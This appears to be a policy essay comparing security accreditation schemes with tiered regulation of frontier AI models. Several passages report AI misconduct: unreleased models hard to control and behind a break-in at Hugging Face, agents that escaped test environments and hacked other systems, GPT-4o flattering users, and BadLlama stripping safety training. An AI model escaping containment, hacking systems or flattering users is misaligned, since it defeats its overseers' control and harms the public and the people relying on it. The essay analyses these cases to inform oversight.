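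A permit required only for release would not cover unreleased models, which are a growing part of the problem. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

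The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But it is publicly known that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a law that applied only at release wouldn't have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

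If developers needed permission only for release, they would also have a reason to keep their strongest models to themselves. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but a developer could still use a model it couldn't control to write its software and design its next model. Outsiders would have fewer chances to notice problems.

Requiring permission only before training would let a regulator decide before a company has spent heavily on a model. Once the money is spent, the company's managers and investors will press hard for permission to use the model, and the regulator may give in, as FedRAMP did with Microsoft's GCC High. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a regulator that had to decide everything before training would refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

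Officials would do better to check different things at each stage. Before training, an official can check whether the developer could contain a dangerous model and protect its weights, since the measures for both are largely in place by then. Before internal use, the official can look at early tests and limit what the model may access. Full capability tests and safeguards against misuse can wait until release. The Defense Department's test-only permission is also worth copying. A developer that wanted to connect a model to the internet for a hacking test would need approval for that specific test, with a time limit and a way to cut the connection.

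Permission to publish a model's weights can't usefully have an expiry date. If a model misbehaves on the developer's own servers, an official can withdraw permission and the developer can switch it off. Once the weights are published, anyone may have a copy that the developer can't switch off. The official should therefore treat approval to publish as permanent and ask for much stronger evidence before granting it.

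### Who accepts the risk for the public

AI companies already have something like an approving official. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board can overrule that decision. On paper, this closely resembles accreditation, with an adviser, a decision-maker and a record of the reasons.

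The main difference is who would suffer if the decision were wrong. When the hospital's official accepts the risk of an old database, an outage would mostly disrupt the hospital's own work. A leak would hurt patients, though, and the breach at the Office of Personnel Management exposed millions of people who had no say in how the agency ran its computers. Still, the official works for a government that voters can remove. If an AI company releases a model that helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will have had no part in choosing the person who accepted that risk.

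Executives also have different reasons to say yes. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring customers another $1 billion in benefits, but would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage of $5 billion exceeds the total benefit to society of $3 billion. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so if the developer is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $500 million, a quarter of what it would earn. An honest executive who thought only of the company would approve the release. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

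The contractor programme avoids this by having the government accept the risk, since the secrets belong to the government. By the same reasoning, a public official should decide whether to approve the most dangerous AI models. That official would probably be biased the other way, toward caution, as military officials are, because a disaster would end their career while a year's delay to a useful model would attract little attention. Delay could also do harm, because Astra's skill at finding software flaws is useful to people who want to fix them. Holding back a release also doesn't remove the risks of internal use.

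However, an AI regulator would have far fewer files to read than a military official. If the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored each released four major models a year, the regulator would have 48 releases to decide on, or about one a week. The number would be lower still because only models in the top tier would need the official's approval. The regulator could also publish the official's name, the criteria and the required documents before a developer starts training, to avoid much of the delay that Carroll found before assessments begin.

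A deadline for the official's decision would also help, provided that missing it didn't count as approval. If it did, a developer could get approval by submitting a file too long to read in time. If the official missed the deadline, the case should go to someone more senior, with a written explanation for the delay.

Naming an official does not by itself make anyone accountable. Military approvals have always had a named official, yet Carroll found that so many people share responsibility for the process that delays are easy to cause and hard to trace. For AI, separate statements signed by two people would be more useful. A senior executive at the developer would list the known problems, the safeguards and the disagreements among staff, and confirm that the list was complete. A public official would then explain in writing why the remaining risk was or wasn't acceptable, and under what conditions.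 If the model later caused harm, investigators could tell whether the developer had left something out or the official had knowingly accepted the danger.

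## Keeping a level up to date after approval

An approval describes a system on the day an official signs it. Suppose the veterans' hospital gets approval for its cancer referral system in January. A year later, staff may have connected the system to an outside laboratory, which gives intruders a new way in. Five more hospitals may have started using it, so an outage would hurt many more patients. Or the hospital may have changed nothing, but criminals may have learned to exploit a flaw in its database software.

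More users can raise a system's level, because a failure would do more harm. If attackers improve, the existing safeguards may no longer be enough, even though the level stays the same because neither MLPS nor FIPS 199 bases it on likelihood. A hospital knows when it has added a laboratory or more users, but it may not notice that attackers have improved unless someone checks. A scheme therefore needs scheduled reviews as well as a duty to report changes.

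### Reassessment under MLPS

China's 2007 rules required operators to arrange an assessment at least once a year at level 3 and every six months at level 4, while the interval at level 5 depended on the system's special security needs. The rules set no interval for level 2, although assessors commonly recommend an assessment every two years. The Ministry of Public Security's 2020 guidance, in DigiChina's translation, calls for a yearly assessment of every network at level 3 or above and includes no shorter interval for level 4. Operators of critical infrastructure must also report major changes promptly, and their regulator then decides again whether the network counts as critical.

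On 8 March 2025, the ministry told operators to update their filings, which can easily describe equipment replaced years ago. On 27 April, it answered 24 questions about the work. *网络安全 2026*, a yearbook from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, summarises both notices. Operators also have to survey the data they hold, look for serious hidden risks and draw up protection plans. The April answers cover how long a filing certificate stays valid and how to grade level 5 systems, and they make a level 5 grade an important factor in deciding whether a system is critical infrastructure.

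Assessors' reports also used to include a score out of 100, but now give only one of the three overall conclusions. A new appendix lists major risks and what the operator has done about them, so next year's assessor can see which problems the operator did not address. NSFOCUS sees this as a move from passing a check towards "dynamic protection". But dropping the score makes a slow decline harder to see, because a hospital that slipped from 95 to 80 over two years could get "basically meets" both times.

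### From three-year approvals to continuous monitoring

The US Office of Management and Budget long required agencies to reauthorise each system at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change. In November 2013, it told agencies to build *continuous monitoring* programmes, which keep collecting evidence about safeguards from scans, logs and equipment lists. An agency with a good programme could replace the three-year review with *ongoing authorisation*, in which the approving official reconsiders the approval as new evidence arrives. Despite the name, continuous monitoring includes some infrequent checks. Software can look for missing updates every day, but staff may test the emergency plan only once a year.

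There is reasonable evidence that frequent checks help when someone has to act on the results. From 2015, the Department of Homeland Security scanned agencies' internet-facing systems and gave the agencies 30 days to fix any critical flaw it found. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that agencies had fixed about 2,500 of some 3,600 flaws (69%) in time over four years.

The department's larger programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, puts monitoring tools inside agencies' networks, and its results have been weaker. The Government Accountability Office examined three agencies in 2020 and found that all three had generally installed the tools, but none had met all the key requirements, and their hardware records were unreliable. Homeland Security had similar trouble with its own network. Its inspector general reported in 2021 that the department had spent more than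 $180 million on monitoring since 2013, but its dashboard contained less than half the required equipment data.

The external scans probably did better because an outside body ran them, they looked for one kind of problem, and each finding came with a deadline. Internal monitoring, like an MLPS assessment, misses any server that isn't on the equipment list, however often its data refreshes. None of these reviews measured whether better monitoring led to fewer breaches.

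### FedRAMP's current reform

Under FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, a cloud provider could go up to a year without updating its security documents, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). Under the replacement, FedRAMP 20x, providers are expected to update the documents as changes occur and support them with measurements that software can collect. Of its four classes, Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels.

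Even a Class A provider must report to agencies every three months on changes, incidents and any weaknesses it has decided to accept. It should also check its machines at least monthly and scan a sample of similar machines every 14 days. The provider should fix a flaw or reduce the danger within four days if attackers could reach the flaw from the internet, could probably exploit it and could do the worst kind of damage. The target for the least urgent flaws is 192 days. From Class B upwards, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also requires providers to verify anything that isn't machine-based, such as written procedures, every three months.

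Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the system's class and the incident's severity. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the deadline for an initial report ranges from 15 minutes for a serious incident in a Class D system to one business day for a minor incident in Class A or B.

The treatment of changes is more relevant to AI. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider puts each significant change into one of four groups:

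- A change of class, such as from B to C, needs a new assessment.
- A routine recurring change is part of normal upkeep.
- A transformative change is a major one, and the provider has to announce it in advance.
- An adaptive change is anything else.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier pilot version, explains that providers can make most significant changes without the government's prior approval. Providers can therefore fix and improve a service quickly, but they also have a reason to describe a large change as a small one, which makes the requirement to keep auditable records important.

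Evidence submitted after approval is useful only if agencies read it. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the rules, requires agencies to review every ongoing report and tell FedRAMP about any concerns. An agency with 100 cloud services would receive 400 reports a year. Unless it has enough staff to review them, more frequent reporting may only increase the number left unread.

FedRAMP also plans to update its rules every year, whereas 11 years passed between the 2008 and 2019 versions of the MLPS baseline. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. In *Time for a Change*, Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 authorisations to end by the close of 2028.

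It is too early to tell whether 20x makes cloud services more secure. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI company Perplexity was the first to get a full Class C certification. At that point, in early November 2026, there were seven Class A certifications and nearly 100 products had started the process. No product had reached Class D, so the services that handle the most sensitive data are the last to get the new kind of monitoring.

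### How far AI moves between reviews

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the *time horizon* of leading AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Growth over a period of *m* months is then:

growth = 2^(m / 3.6)

Applied to the review intervals in security schemes, this gives:

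| Interval | Where it comes from | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | FedRAMP 20x reports | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | MLPS level 4 under the 2007 rules | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | MLPS level 3 | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 3 years | Traditional US authorisation | 10 | About 1,000 times |

These figures describe the time horizons of successive models, mostly on software tasks. A model that a regulator approves in January will not have ten times the time horizon by December, though its developer may well have released another one that does. The figures also don't measure risk, so a tenfold increase in the time horizon does not mean ten times as much expected harm.

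The trend is also weaker on tasks without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's data with company records of real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

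The doubling time seems fairly solid for the tasks METR measures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Over three years, though, a doubling time 10% longer would give about 545-fold growth, and one 10% shorter would give about 2,200-fold growth. An older estimate, in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would give roughly sevenfold growth in one year and 330-fold growth in three. The three-year figures are too uncertain to plan around, but all of them are far too large for a three-year review to make sense.

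Newer models can weaken an older model's safeguards even if the older model stays the same. Suppose a developer's filters pass a test in January against people trying to get around them with that month's AI tools. By December, attackers may have much better tools, but the January result will still be on record as a pass. Stelling and colleagues make the general point that changes in outside threats can require new safeguards even when a model's capabilities haven't changed.

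A fixed review interval would also cover more change if progress sped up. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, a yearly review would span about a hundredfold increase. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such an acceleration, which the company told investors in late 2026 it "may imminently meet" (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Regulators should therefore be able to shorten the interval without waiting for a new law.

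### What can change in a deployed model

A developer can release a new version of a model by training it further and replacing the weights, often under the same product name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update within days. A tier attached to the name "GPT-4o" would have covered both versions, so a regulator needs to know which weights an assessor tested.

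The developer or a customer may add tools to a model or fine-tune it while the original weights stay in place. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface for searching, editing and running code. It solved 12.5% of a set of real software problems, compared with 1.3% when it received relevant files but couldn't work interactively. *Fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can add a skill or weaken a safeguard. A customer may do this through a service that leaves the developer's own copy of the model unchanged.

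Users sometimes find ways to get better results from a model that has not changed. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised one model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Even a careful assessor would have missed this ability before the technique was discovered.

Current rules treat these changes quite differently. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the broadest:

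| Rules | New version | New tools or fine-tuning | Better ways of using the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if capabilities change materially | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, if they undermine the earlier assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it is "substantially modified" | Only if this amounts to a substantial modification | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes, if an update brings an unexpectedly significant gain | Yes, if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies | Not among its listed examples |

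The code also calls for an updated report on a company's most capable models every six months. One exception lets a developer skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, which is risky because the developer can't be sure of that without testing the model again. When a developer substantially modifies a model, California requires a new transparency report but not a new tier, and each large developer's framework has to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relies more on a schedule and introduced risk reports every three to six months.

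Anthropic had earlier tried to base reassessment on progress instead of time. Its October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when *effective compute*, a measure that combines training computation with gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting methods had accumulated. Under a rule like this, assessments become more frequent when progress is faster. But the developer has to estimate its own progress, and an outsider can check a date much more easily than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

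A regulator could combine the two approaches. FedRAMP's groups would work reasonably well for changes the developer makes. Correcting the model's tone would be routine, giving it unrestricted internet access would be transformative, and evidence that it had crossed a capability threshold would require a new assessment. To account for discoveries by users, the regulator would need to review models on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months for those in the top tier. Each review could rerun a few of the most informative tests with the best methods then available, which would be much cheaper than repeating the whole assessment.

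### Why a later tier has little force over released weights

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week.

New safeguards have the same problem. A company can add a filter to its own service overnight or suspend a customer, but someone who runs a downloaded model decides which filters to install. Safeguards that the developer trained into the weights come with the download, but users can remove them with further training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

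Suppose a regulator puts an open model in a low tier, and a year later users find a way to make it much better at designing attacks on power stations. The regulator can raise the tier, then order the developer to stop distributing the model, ask hosting sites to remove it and warn power companies. Law-abiding firms may switch to a patched version, but people who want to attack power stations will keep the old one.

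The assessment before release therefore has to cover changes that a developer could otherwise deal with later. OpenAI did part of this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach High capability. This was a much better test than testing only the ordinary version, which was trained to refuse. But it used 2025 methods, and people will be able to apply later methods to the same weights.

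A regulator could deal with this by requiring a safety margin, so that an open model has to score well below the threshold. The regulator can't use METR's doubling time to set the size of the margin, because it comes from comparing new models with old ones. It would be more useful to take open models from two or three years ago, apply today's best tools and fine-tuning, and measure how much their dangerous capabilities have grown since release. That would give a rough minimum for the margin, although future discoveries could increase capabilities by more.

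### When thresholds should rise

A model can also become less dangerous after approval if the people it might be used against improve their defences. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity depends partly on whether it can break into well-protected systems. If software makers use Astra and similar models to find and fix flaws in their products, Astra may eventually find few that matter. Its rating should then fall, and more security researchers should be able to use it.

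OpenAI's threshold already adjusts partly as defences improve, because it refers to "hardened" systems, and what counts as hardened changes over time. A fixed score on a test of old flaws would not adjust, since a model could still get 100% on ExploitBench long after every browser had received the fixes. MLPS and FIPS 199 levels don't fall when defences improve either. The hospital can lower its level only by reducing the harm, for example by keeping a second way to send urgent referrals.

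Better defences are a sounder reason to relax a threshold than a competitor's release of a similar model. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could fall across the industry. Withholding a model does achieve less if criminals can already use an equally capable one. But if each company treats the last release as the new baseline, the accepted risk can keep growing even if defences have not improved.

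A developer seeking a lower rating should have to retest the model from scratch against current systems. Replaying last year's attacks would prove only that software makers had fixed those flaws, and Astra could find new ones. The test should also include the older software that hospitals and local governments still use, because a fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Biology would usually need a slower timetable, since a software maker can send out an update in a day but a country can't produce and distribute a new vaccine that quickly.

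If a lower rating would let the developer publish the weights, a regulator should also ask for evidence that the better defences will last.

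## Enforcement and proposed national schemes for AI

A regulator needs some way to make a developer retest a model, accept a higher tier or stop distributing weights. Security schemes use fines, the loss of a licence or contract, and publicity.

### Penalties, lost permission and publicity

The American regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied use these measures sparingly. An operator that fails an inspection usually gets a list of faults and a deadline. Punishment tends to follow only serious, repeated or deliberate failures, but it can be severe, including prison for intentionally mishandling classified information.

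Reliability standards for the electric grid became mandatory after a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A task force from the two governments found that several organisations had violated NERC's standards, which were then voluntary. It recommended mandatory standards with penalties, and Congress provided for both in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Companies then faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019, one group of companies agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards.

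However, penalties did not improve the grid's rules. The CIP standards let companies decide which of their assets were critical, and the 2008 survey found that most had named none, even though the standards were already mandatory.

Withdrawing permission works best when the operator can't do without it. A nuclear plant can't run without a licence, so the threat of losing it is very strong. FedRAMP can suspend or revoke a cloud provider's authorisation, but the provider loses only its federal business and can still serve private customers. A defence contractor with enough other business can give up classified work if it finds the rules too burdensome.

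The US health department publicizes breaches of health records that affect more than 500 people by listing them on a website often called the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues think publicity works best where customers care about trust and can leave or sue. But details of a security failure can help attackers, and in 2020 FERC and NERC staff decided to stop publishing penalty notices for CIP violations. An AI regulator could name the developer immediately and publish the technical details once the developer has fixed the problem.

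### What a fine costs under MLPS

Until 2026, Chinese authorities had to begin with a warning and an order to fix the problem. They could fine an operator only if it refused or if harm resulted. Under Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, they can issue the warning, the order and a fine together, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The fines for ordinary network operators begin at 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400:

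| What happened | Fine for the organisation | Fine for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The operator neglected its duties | Up to 50,000 yuan | None |
| It refused to fix the problem, or harm resulted | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Grave consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The Library of Congress reports that the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. The new maximum applies to violations with especially grave consequences, such as the loss of the infrastructure's main functions. The authorities can reduce or waive penalties for minor or first violations.

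None of these fines depends directly on a system's protection level. An operator that neglects a level 4 system faces the same range of fines as one that neglects a level 2 system, unless the neglect causes more harm or the system counts as critical infrastructure.

The lowest fines are also small compared with the cost of complying. Northern Laboratory, the assessor in Shenyang, charged an average of 44,900 yuan for a level 3 assessment in early 2025. If an operator expected a fine of at most 50,000 yuan, skipping the yearly assessment would save money unless the chance of getting caught was above about 90%. The larger fines after a breach and the personal fines for managers are probably much better deterrents.

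Police can act before anything has gone wrong. Xinhua's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026) describes a company in Ningde, Fujian, whose weak security rules risked giving outsiders and maintenance staff access to its core equipment. The police warned the company and set a deadline for repairs, and the report mentions no fine. In nearby Quanzhou, a company left a telephone system online after testing it, and intruders took it over to make calls for illegal purposes. Xinhua reported in October 2026 that the police had penalised the company, but it gave no amount.

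The Ministry of Public Security counted 38,000 administrative cases during its 2026 campaign, according to a statement reproduced in Yangtse Evening Post's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). The count combines network security, data security and personal information cases, so we can't tell how many involved MLPS. The ministry also publicly exposed 652 apps for collecting personal information unlawfully. It described ten sample cases in enough detail for other operators to learn from the mistakes, but it left out the size of any fines and the companies' names, so customers can't avoid those companies.

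Under the amended law, companies that carry out MLPS audits can also face fines of up to 1 million yuan, according to the law firm Fangda Partners. An AI regulator might want a similar power to fine evaluators, since a careless evaluation can put a dangerous model in a low tier.

### Two regulators for the same networks

The Ministry of Public Security has a rival in the Cyberspace Administration of China, a body created in 2014 to coordinate internet policy. The ministry had run MLPS for a decade when the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017 and added separate rules for critical information infrastructure, such as energy and transport networks. The Cyberspace Administration was supposed to oversee these rules with each industry's regulators, but Graham Webster and Paul Triolo explain in DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) that the ministry never fully handed over its cybersecurity work. The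 two bodies argued for years over who would set standards and review equipment.

The ministry's 2020 guidance brought MLPS and the infrastructure rules together under the police. A 2021 regulation confirmed most of this arrangement, but the Cyberspace Administration kept its reviews of the technology that infrastructure operators buy. In the meantime, the operator of a power network might have delayed an expensive upgrade because it didn't know which body's requirements would apply.

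The current law still leaves the boundary between regulators' responsibilities vague. Article 9 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) makes the Cyberspace Administration responsible for overall coordination and "relevant supervision", while the police and other authorities supervise cybersecurity "within the scope of their respective responsibilities".

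Internet regulators in Shanghai and Chongqing have punished companies for similar security failures. Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases On Network Data Security Protection* (2026) summarises cases from the Cyberspace Administration's Shanghai office. In one, the office warned and fined a company that provided IT services for logistics firms because it had exposed a database to the internet and had never assessed its MLPS level. MLex's *Tech company in China's Chongqing receives correction order for cybersecurity lapses* (2026) reports that Chongqing's internet regulator warned another company partly because it hadn't fixed critical flaws.

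A second regulator can catch operators that the first has missed, and Chinese law forbids two fines for the same act. But a company may have to satisfy two sets of inspectors with different priorities, and each regulator may assume that the other is handling a problem.

The Cyberspace Administration regulates much more than network security. In 2025, its local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That campaign covered online content, personal information and data security. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* records a far larger penalty than any in Article 61. The Beijing office fined the video platform in February 2026 after a surge in pornographic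 content, and also cited unrepaired security weaknesses. A platform with a limited compliance budget might reasonably spend it on removing content first.

We don't have public evidence that this rivalry caused a particular breach. Its clearest effect was several years of uncertainty about who was in charge. Similar uncertainty would be a serious problem for AI because several generations of models could appear in that time. AI developers in the United States already deal with many agencies. People the RAND team interviewed complained that the number of official contacts was confusing, and the team recommended naming a lead agency. In a tiered scheme, one body should have the final say on a model's grade, even if others help to test it.

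### RAND's four options for frontier AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways for the United States to improve security at frontier AI developers. They rated each on the security it would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how well it would limit the burden on industry:

| Option | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Limits the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
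| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the team's judgements, since nobody has tried the options on AI developers. They mostly concern theft and tampering, so a "high" security rating doesn't mean that an option would stop a paying customer from misusing a model.

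Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law covering developers of general-purpose models, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it. Training compute would determine the tier. The proposal's illustrative thresholds put models above 10^26 operations in Tier 1, those between 10^23 and 10^26 in Tier 2, and the rest in Tier 3. Tier 1 developers would have to defend against hostile states and let government experts try to break in. Tier 2 developers would meet a basic set of requirements and undergo yearly audits, and Tier 3 developers would register their models and certify their own compliance.

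A developer that failed an audit might have 30 days to fix a critical problem or 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the institute could fine it, suspend training or deployment, and publish the failure. The suggested fines start at $100,000 for problems such as late incident reports. For systemic failures they start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continues. A cap would limit total fines to a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%.

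That cap affects companies very differently. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1 billion, which it would reach after 198 days at the daily rate. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could owe at most $400,000, even if it had trained a dangerous model with money from investors. For the start-up, the power to stop training is a much stronger threat than the fine.

The illustrative tiers also share the weakness of all compute thresholds. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall into Tier 2, where the law wouldn't require protection against hostile states.

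**Authorisation for federal use.** FedRAMP would get an AI branch, and developers would need its approval only if federal agencies use their models. The government would assign a low, moderate or high level according to the data a model handles and the decisions it informs. An outside assessor would test the developer's security, and an authorisation might last two years. The main sanction would be to suspend or revoke it.

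The levels may be too ambitious. The high level, for secret and top secret data, would require RAND's security level 5, which Nevo and colleagues thought was not yet achievable. The moderate level would require level 4, but developers' public statements in 2025 suggested they had reached around level 3 at best. If those gaps remain, the programme could approve models only for the least sensitive work, or officials would have to grant exceptions from the start.

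**Industry certification.** Developers would set up a consortium, write shared standards and hire accredited auditors. The standards would apply only to members and would have no tiers. A member that didn't fix its failures could lose its certificate, and the consortium would publish the reasons. The team thinks companies might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But the consortium would need members, so it would have a reason to keep the rules lenient.

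Peer pressure is also a weak sanction. NERC can fine power companies because Congress authorised it to enforce standards, and the payment card industry can stop a shop that breaks its rules from taking cards. An AI consortium could get similar leverage if cloud companies agreed to rent large numbers of chips only to certified developers. However, several of the biggest cloud companies also build frontier models or invest in companies that do, so they would be policing themselves and their competitors.

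The **voluntary cooperation** option has no required coverage, tiers or sanctions. The government would help write standards, share threat intelligence, test developers' defences and screen their employees, and developers could choose which help to accept. The low ratings are fair for a scheme that consists of nothing else, but most of this help would be just as useful under the other three options, since a developer that has to defend against hostile states will need intelligence about them.

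### What exists in December 2026

Existing rules resemble parts of these options, but none closely matches the first:

| Rules | Legal force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
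| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | None |

The EU's powers are the strongest. The European Commission has exclusive authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which avoids the rivalry seen in China. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the market.

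The Commission may soon test these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

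The lawyers have a reasonable argument, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a developer may have to notify the Commission during training that a model has crossed the compute threshold, so some of the Act's obligations can apply before release. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission's large fines will be of little use against accidents with unreleased models.

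California's fines are much smaller than the EU's. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. But California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which is very useful because it makes the developer's own capability tiers partly binding. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

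Under these laws, neither California nor New York can refuse permission to release a model. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

China's Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026, identifies risks and recommends ways to reduce them. It focuses more than earlier editions on AI agents, whose online actions can affect the physical world. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explains that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk, even though the framework carries no penalty.

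Binding rules may follow. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. Any binding rules could use the tiers in the draft standard for grading AI applications.

MLPS took 23 years to develop from a short order into a duty in national law, and legislators can't take that long over AI. They also need to decide who will assign the tiers, because repeating the vague wording of Article 9 could restart the argument between the police and the Cyberspace Administration.

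### Should tiers be binding?

The main argument for binding tiers is that the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Developers already have good reasons to protect their weights, their most valuable product, from theft, but those reasons reflect only what the developers themselves could lose.

Under a voluntary framework, a company that spends six months improving its security may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and it can rewrite the framework if the pressure becomes too great. A binding rule imposes the same delay on both companies. Mitch and colleagues worry that developers might do only the minimum under binding rules, but developers can also do only the minimum under frameworks they wrote themselves.

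Security rules can keep small companies out of a market. Many American firms with fewer than 50 employees report that the security requirements for defence work are a major barrier, because they have no security team and must keep paying for upgrades, training and assessments.

How far this applies to AI depends on where the tiers begin. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and a company that can afford this can also afford a security team. But 10^23 operations would cost only about $140,000, so RAND's illustrative Tier 2 would impose yearly audits on some start-ups and university laboratories.

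A regulator could avoid most of this by starting audits at a higher threshold and asking smaller developers only to register and run a few free tests. Exempting every company with low revenue would be riskier, since a small firm can train or distil a dangerous model. If the tests found a dangerous capability, the firm would need stronger safeguards whatever its size, and the government could help pay for them.

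Technical standards take a long time to write. NIST usually publishes drafts and consults widely, and Mitch and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with AI developers. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of leading models would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year drafting process. Mitch and colleagues also compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several, including ways to monitor how people interact with the weights.

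NIST has started a pilot project to produce early drafts of standards faster, but it could lock in a bad method before anyone finds a better one. A law can avoid much of this problem by setting the goal and leaving the method to guidance that the regulator updates every year. For instance, the law could require developers to detect and stop any attempt to copy model weights. Developers already know enough to start on this, and the regulator could add limits on outgoing data or new hardware protections to the guidance as these measures improve.

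Strict rules in one country could help developers in another. If American companies had to wait for audits while foreign companies didn't, customers might switch to less safe foreign models, and the United States would lose influence over the technology.

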